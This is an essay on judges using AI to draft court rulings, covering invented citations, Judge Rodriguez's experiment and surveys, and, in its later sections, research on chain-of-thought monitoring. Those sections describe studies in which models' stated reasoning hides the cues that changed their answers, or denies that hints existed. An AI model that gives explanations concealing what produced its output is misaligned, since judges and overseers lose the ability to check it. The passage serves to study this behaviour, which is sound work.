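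Two incidents are too few to settle which, and they are not a random sample. Unreviewed drafts probably contain cruder errors, which outsiders notice more easily, so such drafts will be over-represented among the cases that become public. *s* is also probably much higher than 1% for model-assisted drafts, because someone rushed enough to use a model without checking its output is rushed in general. That would make the judges' explanation more believable, but it would also mean that courts tend to skip review when they need it.

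The corrected Mississippi order is better evidence than any of this. Wingate's chambers knew by 22 July that the first version was badly wrong and had every reason to check the replacement line by line, yet they issued it still citing *Cousins*, a case that does not exist. Either someone reviewed the replacement and missed the invented case, or the chambers skipped review twice within days, the second time after a warning. The defence fits neither possibility well, although this is only one citation and the correction was hurried.

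### Who finds the errors

In all three cases, someone on the losing or opposing side was the first to tell the court about the errors: the state's lawyers in Mississippi, the company's lawyers in New Jersey, and Shahid in Georgia. None of the judges is known to have found a problem unprompted.

An opponent is often well placed to notice such errors. The state knew who was suing it, and the company knew what it had said, so they could recognise the false parties and quotations on a first reading. The losing side also has a reason to complain, while the winner has little reason to report an error that helps it, so the court depends on the loser to point it out. The plaintiffs in Mississippi must have seen as soon as they read the restraining order that it named eleven extra plaintiffs, but the order was in their favour, and the state filed the motion.

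Invented precedents are harder for opponents to catch than false facts, because a party can't tell from knowing its own case that *Cousins* is fake. Somebody has to look it up. Within two days of the restraining order, the state's lawyers had listed its faults, but apparently reporters added *Cousins* to the list. In Georgia, the appeal court ruled more than a year after the order was signed, and Shahid could appeal only with the court's permission.

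The known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how many flawed orders there are. They come from cases with an active opponent who could read the ruling closely and had a reason to fight it. Even the public tracker that Demir cites can include only errors that somebody noticed. Courts also issue many orders that nobody contests, such as judgments against tenants who do not turn up and borrowers who never dispute the debt. A busy judge may be most tempted to sign a draft unread in these cases, since they look routine.

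Shahid's original divorce was one of them. The court granted it before ChatGPT existed, while she was living in Texas and, by her account, unaware of the case. If a court granted such a divorce today using a draft from the husband's lawyer, the draft could cite invented precedents, and no opposing party would be there to check them.

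## US judges who decide first and let a model write the draft

Wingate and Neals both said their flawed drafts had escaped review. A fairer test of oversight is a judge who uses language models openly, knows their faults and checks what they write. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, is probably the best example. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that he teaches a law school course on searching electronic evidence, has published his own experiments with AI, and co-founded a consortium that teaches other judges about it. Like other judges who defend the practice, he says he decides the case himself and at most uses a model to help write up the result.

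### How Rodriguez works

Rodriguez starts preparing for a hearing by giving the court filings to an AI tool, which returns a timeline and the parties' claims. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Rodriguez's clerks would need half an hour to an hour for the timeline alone. He may then ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. If a party wants judgment without a trial, he uploads all the evidence and asks the tool to find relevant passages, such as remarks that sound discriminatory in an age discrimination case. He also prepares on his own, and then he decides. Sometimes, in an area of law he knows especially well, he has the tool draft the ruling.

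His staff must clear any new tool with him and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

In *Judging AI* (2025), Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders that he would file, and "will not currently" do so. By April 2026 he was using it to draft some rulings. He had left himself room to change his mind, and the tools had improved, but he had set the limit himself and could change it without telling anyone.

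In this routine, the model has already picked out facts for Rodriguez, and perhaps criticised one side's case, by the time he decides. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeal judge, is stricter about the order. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) sets out ten phases. In the first, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does some legal research and settles the direction of the analysis without AI. The model then writes a neutral summary, and the judge tests it by asking for the best argument on each side. The model drafts a ruling only once the court has taken a position. Near the end, a person checks every citation and compares every factual statement with the record.

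Schlegel's sample instruction for the draft tells the model to grant or deny the request "for the following reasons" and leaves a blank for the judge's reasons. A judge who fills it in properly has decided the reasoning as well as the outcome.

### The Texas election ruling, by hand and by machine

Rodriguez's best-known experiment came from *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a challenge to some two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez and his clerks wrote about 130 pages of factual findings and legal conclusions in the traditional way. After publishing them, he tried the same job with Merlin, a document-search tool that then ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now several generations old. He gave it the testimony, exhibits, briefs and his earlier orders,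 but not the finished ruling, so that the ruling would not influence the answer.

Rodriguez asked the model about only one of the provisions in his ruling, which makes it a crime to canvass voters for pay in the presence of a mail-in ballot. His first prompt requested a legal opinion on whether this restriction violated free speech. The model produced 1,685 summaries of the documents and wrote a 12-page answer from them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other provisions and with parties who had not challenged this one, some of whom were no longer in the case. On standing (whether a plaintiff has enough at stake to sue), the model listed the ways an organisation can qualify without establishing which plaintiffs did. It applied the same demanding constitutional test that Rodriguez had, but he suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than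 the state.

In his second prompt, Rodriguez asked only for facts. He named the plaintiffs to describe and asked for examples of witnesses' confusion about the provision and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. This time he got ten pages, which impressed him. The draft said, for instance, that a teachers' union had largely replaced canvassing with texts, letters and calls, and that a state official would have to do research to know whether a meal counted as payment. Rodriguez called the examples of curtailed outreach specific and accurate.

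Several of the examples he reproduces attribute a group's retreat to the election law as a whole, although the question was about one provision. Witnesses at the trial had often discussed several provisions together. Someone would have to check the transcript to see which one each witness meant, which takes longer than confirming that the witness made the statement.

The time saved is uncertain. Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that a ruling like this could take two months instead of ten, including time to check the draft, but this is an estimate because he never produced a full ruling this way. Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which the tool took minutes to draft findings that had taken the judge's team weeks, though the result needed some fact-checking. Saving weeks on the findings would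 not cut eight months from the process, so most of the gain would have to come from faster searching, legal research and analysis. However, Rodriguez had concluded from his first prompt that he should not ask Merlin for legal conclusions. He did not publish an error count for the drafts or the time it took to check them.

The experiment shows that even an early version of the model could find and organise relevant testimony in a huge record when someone who knew the case told it what to look for. It is much weaker evidence about oversight. Rodriguez had sat through the trial and spent months writing the answer, so he recognised at once that ten of the twelve pages were useless. A judge who used the model instead of writing would not have that knowledge. A fair test of oversight would be to give the draft to a judge who had heard the evidence and chosen a result but written nothing, and then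 count what she missed.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed Rodriguez's decision on this provision. Jones (2026), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, held that the law was clear enough for ordinary people to understand and that Rodriguez's reasoning rested on hypothetical cases. She gave little weight to the testimony, which also appears in the model's draft, of the official who would have needed to do research. The reversal is not evidence against AI drafting, because the ruling under appeal was the handwritten one.

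Even so, Jones added a footnote about an interview in which Rodriguez had described using AI on a Texas election case. She wrote that it was "uncertain" whether he meant this case, and warned against letting the public think that judges outsource their judgment. Zeller, a lawyer at the company JetStream, objects that the article she cited made clear that the experiment came after the ruling. He is right, and the footnote was unfair to Rodriguez. But the footnote also shows a gap in Rodriguez's practice. He is about as open as a judge can be, yet the appeal judges were relying on a newspaper to guess whether AI had played a part in the ruling before them. Schlegel's ten-phase guide would not have helped them, since it tells chambers to record the model's errors for their own use but does not tell them to inform the parties.

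### How many judges do this

The best figures come from a Northwestern University survey, which Rodriguez co-wrote, although he saw only anonymised answers. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 judges then active in four kinds of federal court, representing each kind of court in proportion to its number of judges. They sent the questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) replied.

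About 62% of those judges had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common task was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question (1.8%) used AI to draft documents that they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two said they used AI to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

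With numbers this small, the true share of judges who have AI draft their rulings could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, even if those who replied were typical. The replies may also be skewed, because enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, or users more reluctant to admit using AI. Fifteen judges gave inconsistent answers, first saying that they used particular tools and later ticking "I don't use AI in my work". The survey suggests that drafting with AI was rare among federal judges at the end of 2025, but it can't show how often clerks did it, since some judges said they did not know what their staff used AI for.

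A third of judges permitted AI in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Several who permitted it did not allow it for writing. "We write the opinions", one said, adding that clerks were welcome to use AI for research.

A smaller study co-written by Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, includes judges who do let a model draft. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, the researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states for an hour each in October and November 2025. All were early adopters, and all agreed that the judge must still make the decision. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that they mostly used AI for low-risk work such as planning speeches and training. Some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after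 deciding the case independently. Several compared the tool to an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

The judges were describing their own habits, and few judges would tell an interviewer that a machine had decided a case. The study's partner was the research institute of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to courts. But several judges said they had stopped using AI for legal research because checking the output took as much time as the tool saved, which is more believable because it reflects poorly on the product. If careful checking often cancels the time saved, a judge who reports saving a lot of time has either found tasks that are easy to check or is checking less.

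### The comparison with law clerks

The most natural defence of these judges is that few of them wrote every word of their rulings before using a model. A clerk drafts, the judge edits and signs, and the legal system treats the ruling as hers. Whether it matters that a model replaces the clerk as drafter depends on what a judge gets from a clerk besides text.

A judge can question a clerk about a draft. Suppose a clerk writes that a group stopped driving voters to the polls because of the canvassing restriction. The judge can ask whether the witness meant that provision, and the clerk may admit that he assumed it. A model will also answer, but it produces new text, which may not reflect what led to the original sentence. The links that Merlin attaches to its statements are more useful than the model's explanation, because the judge can open the transcript and read the page. However, the links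 don't show what the draft left out, while a clerk who noticed awkward testimony can mention it without being asked.

The model can search 5,000 pages of the record faster than any intern. Rodriguez asked an intern to summarise how voters cast ballots from their cars, using one witness's testimony from one day. Merlin answered a similar question within seconds, using testimony from several witnesses, though Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and better suited to pasting into an opinion. But the model has only what the court uploads, so it lacks information such as a witness's hesitation. If it writes from its own summaries, as it did after the first prompt, a mistake in a summary can pass into the draft. One judge told Jaitley et al. about a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

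The judge answers for the ruling whether a clerk or a model drafts it, and the public seldom learns which clerk wrote it. But clerks have careers to lose, and one judge in the survey treats citing invented cases as grounds for dismissal, which gives clerks a strong reason to look up each case. Nobody can give a model such a reason, so the judge has to assign the checking to a person.

Models also make different errors from clerks, who misread or miss cases but rarely make them up. A clerk in the survey wrote a memo for her judge and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Better tools would now invent fewer cases, but part of the judge's difficulty is learning which errors to expect. Over a year she learns that a clerk is careless with dates and sound on procedure, but a model's weaknesses vary with the prompt and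 may change with the next version.

The comparison with clerks supports the practice only up to a point. Courts have long accepted rulings whose words came from someone else, but that does not show that judges supervised their clerks well. One surveyed judge doubted that they had, worrying about missing nuances in employees' work that would have been obvious to someone doing the work personally, and expected the risk to be greater with AI.

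Defenders can reply that nobody proposes to dismiss the clerks. A clerk could direct the model, check its draft against the record and answer the judge's questions about it. This is a good arrangement if the clerk does check the record, but a clerk who has only read the draft knows little more about it than the judge does.

### When the winning side writes the ruling

Rodriguez argues in *Judging AI* that a lazy judge has never needed AI, because she can copy the winning party's brief. The divorce order in *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the husband's lawyer apparently drafted, suggests he is right. Courts have long tolerated proposed orders written by a party's lawyer, so it might seem odd to hold a draft to a higher standard when it comes from a model, which has no client.

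But a model's draft can be just as one-sided as a lawyer's. In his second prompt, Rodriguez asked for examples of confusion about the law and evidence that the law had limited speech, but not for witnesses who had understood it or groups that had carried on as before. The plaintiffs' lawyers would have written much the same thing if he had asked them for proposed findings. He had a good reason to ask for only one side, since he had already weighed the evidence and ruled for the plaintiffs. A judge who sent the same prompt before weighing the evidence would receive a persuasive case for one side that looked like neutral findings.

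When a lawyer writes the draft, the parties at least know who wrote it and what interest that lawyer has. If the court shares the draft with the other side before signing, the opponent can point out a witness it leaves out. The parties normally don't see a model's draft or know what the judge asked for.

One-sided findings of fact are also hard to undo. As Jones explains in the Texas case, an appeal court considers legal questions afresh but overturns a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error. This deference makes sense largely because the trial judge saw the witnesses and weighed what they said. Findings that a model selected and a judge approved would get the same deference if the appeal court did not know where they came from. Yet Rodriguez thinks AI is most promising for fact-finding, because that work takes up so much of a judge's time after a trial.

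A judge could reduce the problem by asking the model for the best findings for each side, or by sending her draft findings to both parties for comment. Asking the parties is safer, because the loser knows the record and wants to find the gaps, but it would use up some of the time the model saved.

### What a judge may miss by not writing

One objection is that even a careful judge who hands over the writing loses the warning she would get if she tried to write the opinion and couldn't justify the result. Several judges in the Northwestern survey feared something similar. One described AI as a threat to the "diet of research and analysis" that judges and clerks need to keep their skills.

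Rodriguez's first prompt produced a vague answer about which plaintiffs had standing to challenge the canvassing restriction. When a person's draft is vague, it is often because the evidence is thin. Rodriguez blamed his prompt, rewrote it and got specific examples. He had some confidence in doing so because he had already written the findings by hand and knew that he had found enough evidence. A judge who had not done this could not have told whether the vagueness came from the prompt or from thin evidence. She would probably have tried another prompt, and a model that is told what to show will usually produce something to support it.

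A weaker form of this test remains when a clerk writes the draft, because the clerk can tell the judge that he cannot make the argument work. If a model drafts the ruling, it is possible that no person has tried to write out the argument.

A judge who writes a ruling by hand can still reason badly, since people are good at producing arguments for what they already believe. Rodriguez's team spent ten months on its ruling, and the Fifth Circuit still called the analysis "shoddy". That is weak evidence of careless reasoning, because judges can disagree about the Constitution even when both have reasoned carefully, but it does show that laborious rulings can fail too.

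A better reply is that many rulings leave the judge little to discover by writing them. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, loaded her own past orders into two AI tools so she could ask them to draft the legal standard for a given type of issue, according to Everlaw's *Bringing Generative AI to the Judiciary with Judge Allison Goddard*. She had already worked out those standards, so rewriting them would teach her nothing. The same reasoning supports Rodriguez's practice of using AI drafts only in areas he knows well. That practice carries some risk, because a judge who is sure of the law may be less likely to notice when a case is unusual, but the objection is still weak for routine orders.

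Defenders can say that in harder cases a judge may test her reasoning in other ways. Schlegel has the model argue both sides before the court settles its position. One sceptical judge in the survey suggested using AI to propose other conclusions after chambers had reached its own. Both are useful, and a judge writing alone might never do either. But the judge then has to decide which of two polished texts the record supports, and she may already lean towards the first one she read.

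Much therefore depends on what a judge has decided before she asks for a draft. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court, told Wu that with a draft in hand "you can plus it up with relevant facts and additional case law". He also insists that judges must not replace their own judgment with the tool's. But if a judge adds facts and cases after the draft, she chose the result before she had some of her reasons. This may be harmless in an order extending a deadline, but in a dispute over which witness to believe, those reasons are most of the decision.

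Judges who favour AI disagree about whether to let it write the draft. A panel's workflow in Thomson Reuters' *The judges guide to AI adoption without compromising authority* has the judge look at the case before the AI does, as Schlegel's does, but then has her draft all substantive legal content herself. She still tests her decision by writing it out, but loses much of the time that AI drafting would save.

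As a compromise, the judge could fill in Schlegel's blank at some length before the model writes anything. In the eviction case, she might note in half a page that the notice was two days late, that she believed the tenant about the heating, why the lease did not excuse the landlord, and which precedent worried her. If she can't finish the half page, she has learned what writing the ruling would have taught her. Otherwise, the model has reasons to follow, and she can check its draft against them. The note would take perhaps twenty minutes, and if she saved a dated copy, an appeal court could compare it with the ruling she signed.

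## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasoning shows what produced its answer

A judge who writes her reasons before asking a model for a draft knows where those reasons came from. If the model supplies them, she has only its text to go on. If the draft favours a landlord, for example, it may give a sound argument that isn't why the model favoured the landlord. Researchers have been testing since 2023 how often a model's stated reasons report what produced its answer. Most of them have used exam questions, so applying their results to courts takes some care.

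### The computation, the chain of thought and the printed reasons

Suppose a clerk gives a model the eviction file and asks who should win. The model produces its answer through a very long series of arithmetic operations on numbers that represent the text, and nobody can read this computation as an argument. Many models also write a chain of thought before they answer. The model then writes the draft, which contains the reasons that the judge reads and the parties eventually receive.

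A model's chain of thought helps produce its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in each step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input for the next step. But this process doesn't require the text to mention everything that affected the answer.

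A judge usually sees only the reasons the model prints. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues what AI companies let outsiders monitor. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models a summary of the chain of thought but not the chain itself. Anthropic could return the reasoning, but some of its newest models omitted it by default. A judge using a court's own drafting software may not get even a summary.

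A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, whether or not that reasoning is correct. For example, a draft ruling that misreads a lease is still faithful if the misreading led to the result. If the model instead favoured the landlord because of his surname but justified the result by the law, the draft is unfaithful, even if it states the law perfectly.

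The faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning matters most when the model proposes the outcome. If the judge has already decided for the tenant and tells the model to write that up, as in Schlegel's sample instruction, she knows what produced the outcome. She may still not know why the draft relies on one witness and ignores another.

### How researchers test for unmentioned influences

Since researchers can't read the computation, they change what goes into the model and see what comes out. They ask a question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with an added cue that should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, they count the cue as having influenced the model, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. The result is a disclosure rate:

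disclosure rate = (cases where the cue changed the answer and the reasoning names it) / (all cases where the cue changed the answer)

For example, suppose researchers add a sentence to each of 100 eviction files describing the landlord as a well-known local businessman. If the sentence changes the outcome in 20 files, and the model's reasoning mentions it in 5 of those, the disclosure rate is 5/20, or 25%. The other 80 files don't count because the sentence didn't change their outcomes, so the reasoning didn't need to mention it.

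A judge who reads one of these files and finds no mention of the businessman learns little. Suppose the reasoning mentions the cue only where it changed the outcome. Then 95 files do not mention it, and it changed the outcome in 15 of those, or about 16%. Before reading the reasoning, she would have put the risk at 20%. If the disclosure rate were 75%, the risk in a file with no mention would fall to 5 in 85, or about 6%. A mention is much more useful to her, because it shows that something improper affected the result.

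### What happened when researchers planted cues

Miles Turpin and colleagues started this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority. The models' answers moved towards the suggestion, but their explanations did not mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, the cues that had influenced the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought, which omitted these cues, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a judge should not take thoroughness as a sign of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026)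 describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, though their answers had depended on one.

Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong answer. One cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen this answer before, and a third offered a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer that the cue suggested. Another model graded the reasoning in these cases and judged that it acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was not reliably higher for larger ones.

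Disclosure varied greatly with the kind of cue. Models disclosed the leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The two cues they disclosed least have close equivalents in court, which could arise without anyone planting them. A clerk may note that a senior judge thinks the claim is sound, or the file may contain an earlier draft that favoured the landlord.

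Every version of the test has found influences that the reasoning left out, but the exact percentages are less reliable than this general pattern. A second grading method put the overall rate at 82.6% for the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Young ran each question only once with each cue and once without any. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so some switches may have had nothing to do with the cue, which would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

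*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, has the most relevant results for a judge who never sees the chain of thought. Young searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words connected with the cue, in 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer the cue suggested.

| Where words connected with the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 32.4% |
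| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the cue in about two-thirds of the cases. The most extreme example was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its chain of thought contained such words in 93% of cases, but none of its 819 visible answers did.

Word searches miss paraphrases, and a word like "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons. The questions also asked the model to pick one option, so some answers may have been too short to explain anything. A draft ruling is far longer, but the extra length goes to stating the facts and the law and applying the law to the facts. A model that imitates real rulings is unlikely to add that a note about the landlord's reputation affected the result.

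*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This is a fair point, because leaving something out is different from giving a false account. The remark about the businessman may have led the model to reread the lease and find a clause it had overlooked, which then decided the case. If so, the printed reasons would be genuine. But a landlord with the same lease and no such remark in his file would have lost, and neither ruling would show why the outcomes differed.

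### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Planted cues are artificial, and models might be more faithful when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 15 models pairs of factual questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

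They used 4,834 pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no, by at least 5 points, across the whole group of similar questions.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

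By this standard, the rate of unfaithful pairs ran from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

One flagged pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, in one case reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, its stated reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it, because the change of standard is obvious only when the two are compared.

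Arcuschin and colleagues concede that different wordings may have led the models to recall different facts. This can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of each model's flagged pairs, the facts stayed consistent and only the argument changed. The researchers could also partly detect the leaning towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began.

A judge could try something similar by asking the model neutrally, in separate conversations, whether the landlord's late notice is valid and whether it is invalid. If both answers are yes, she should discard them. If the answers are consistent, she has learned much less, because a model can be consistently biased.

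The same researchers found invalid steps in solutions that reached the right answer to hard mathematics problems. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation has solutions. For *n* = 2 it tried a single set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, but its reasoning showed no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid.

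Rulings contain many stock sentences, and a draft may include one because it is customary. For example, it may state that the court has carefully considered all the evidence. If the judge signs the draft without having considered it all carefully, the sentence is false, and the rest of the text may not show it.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying sound ones. They stress that most of the reasoning they examined was faithful. Their method depends on questions with a definite answer, and they expect unfaithfulness to be harder to detect where several arguments are valid. Many legal questions that reach a judge have more than one valid argument.

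A more recent method, used in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), starts from the model's explanation and tests it by changing details of ordinary prompts and observing whether the model's behaviour changes too. This revealed many more cases of unfaithful reasoning, and some where the chain of thought contained nothing false but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted what the model did. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings did not explain its behaviour any better than the written transcript alone. That result comes from a small model, Qwen3-8B, but it gives courts no reason to expect such tools to establish what produced a draft.

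### One legal question, two sound answers

The experiment closest to a judge's work uses no planted cue. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 decisions of American federal appeals courts in which one judge on the panel had dissented. They had a language model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and change the names. They then asked three leading models of the time which side should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words and using the settings that should make a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

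Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, though its settings allowed more randomness.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem for ordinary courts. Experienced judges had disagreed on these cases, and the researchers counted a model as unstable on a question if even one answer in 20 differed. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones may be more stable.

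The reasoning behind the changed answers is more worrying than how often they changed. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The models found that the restriction met this standard when they upheld it and failed it when they struck it down.

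A judge who received either draft would have found its reasoning acceptable and could not have learned from it that the next attempt might favour the other side. The difference may have come from something as trivial as the order in which the company's computers added numbers, which can slightly change the rounding.

This does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. Each chain of argument may have led to its own conclusion, with chance affecting an early word and the rest following from it. But even a faithful account of one attempt doesn't explain why one side lost if the model would have favored that side when given the same file an hour later.

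Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models with James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The comparison is unfair to a judge who thinks the case through before agreeing with the draft, but much fairer to one who would have signed any draft.

She could look for instability by asking more than once. If a model favours the landlord in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all agree is

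*p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 70%, two attempts agree 58% of the time, but five agree only about 17% of the time. Five short answers would therefore usually reveal the problem. In a milder case, where *p* is 95%, they usually wouldn't, because all five would agree about 77% of the time.

Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the three models, yet it matched the real court's decision only 52.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, partly because the cases were close and the summaries were short. Different models agreed with one another in 70% to 79% of comparisons, much more often than they agreed with the courts. If a judge checks one model's answer against another's, the two may therefore agree because they share the same leaning.

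In an experiment more favourable to the models, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. This resembles the first half of the test with planted cues, since sympathy for the defendant should be legally irrelevant.

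Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Legally irrelevant factors swayed human judges more easily, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. If a cue has no effect, the stated reasoning doesn't need to mention it, so this result is evidence against assuming that irrelevant details affect every draft. But it covers only one model, one case and one irrelevant factor, and Young's models did change their answers because of a professor's opinion. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges, not replicate them. Whether human judges' stated reasons are more faithful is a separate dispute.

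### When a chain of thought is worth reading

Many of the cue experiments used questions that a model could answer without writing much down. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without any calculation, so its chain of thought can easily leave the suggestion out. If a task is too hard to do without writing down the steps, the chain of thought has to contain at least some of them.

Suppose a landlord claims fourteen months of arrears, with several part payments and a rent increase halfway through. A model that can't do the whole sum at once has to write out the balance month by month. If it leaves out the March payment, a clerk with access to the chain of thought could find the mistake there, even though the draft might give only the total.

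There is good evidence that access to a model's chain of thought helps with oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the method imperfect but promising. Young's word searches also support it, since they found the cue mentioned in about 88% of chains of thought and about 33% of visible answers. A court that wants appeal judges to see what a model contributed should therefore ask its supplier to keep the chains of thought, because the judges would learn much less from the drafts alone.

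A chain of thought can include all the necessary working and still omit the reason for the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process (which steps the model took) from questions about influence (why it gave that answer). In a rent dispute, how the model calculated the arrears is a question of process. Influence would include whether the landlord's reputation made the model read an ambiguous receipt in his favour, and the monthly sums would look equally orderly whether or not it did.

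The advantage may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that make chains of thought less useful to an overseer: solving problems without writing down the steps, and controlling what the chain contains. Models that predicted text better after their first stage of training also reasoned better without writing. Some later training methods increased models' control over the chain. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*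 (2026) that many of the properties that make advanced AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

This research mainly concerns AI systems that carry out long tasks and might do something harmful along the way. None of it measured the effect on legal drafts. Next year's model will probably do internally some of the reasoning that a court clerk can read today.

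### Can a judge ignore where the argument came from?

The best reply to these experiments is that a judge can check an argument without knowing what produced it. If a lease requires two months' notice, the landlord gave only one, and a binding precedent holds that short notice is void, the tenant wins. That holds whether the model wrote the argument because it understood the lease or because the tenant's name came first in the file. Courts already treat lawyers' arguments this way. A lawyer argues for the side that pays her, and judges don't ask whether her brief accurately records how she came to believe it.

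This reply is largely right when the law and the facts point to one answer. In those cases, a judge who checks each step of the draft against the file and the law reports can safely disregard the chain of thought, but she still has to look for what the draft leaves out.

The case for checking a model's arguments on their merits is less convincing when the law leaves room for judgement, such as when a court must decide whether a landlord acted reasonably or a witness was credible. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the expert who read the opposite answers checked the arguments this way, and all of them passed. In such cases the check confirms that a court could reach the result, but it can't show why the model reached that result rather than the opposite one.

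A bias can hide in that gap. Imagine 100 eviction cases so close that a court could properly decide each one either way, and a model whose drafts favour the landlord in 65 of them. Every draft cites the right law and gives respectable reasons. If the model had no leaning and the cases were evenly balanced, we would expect about 50 results for landlords, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

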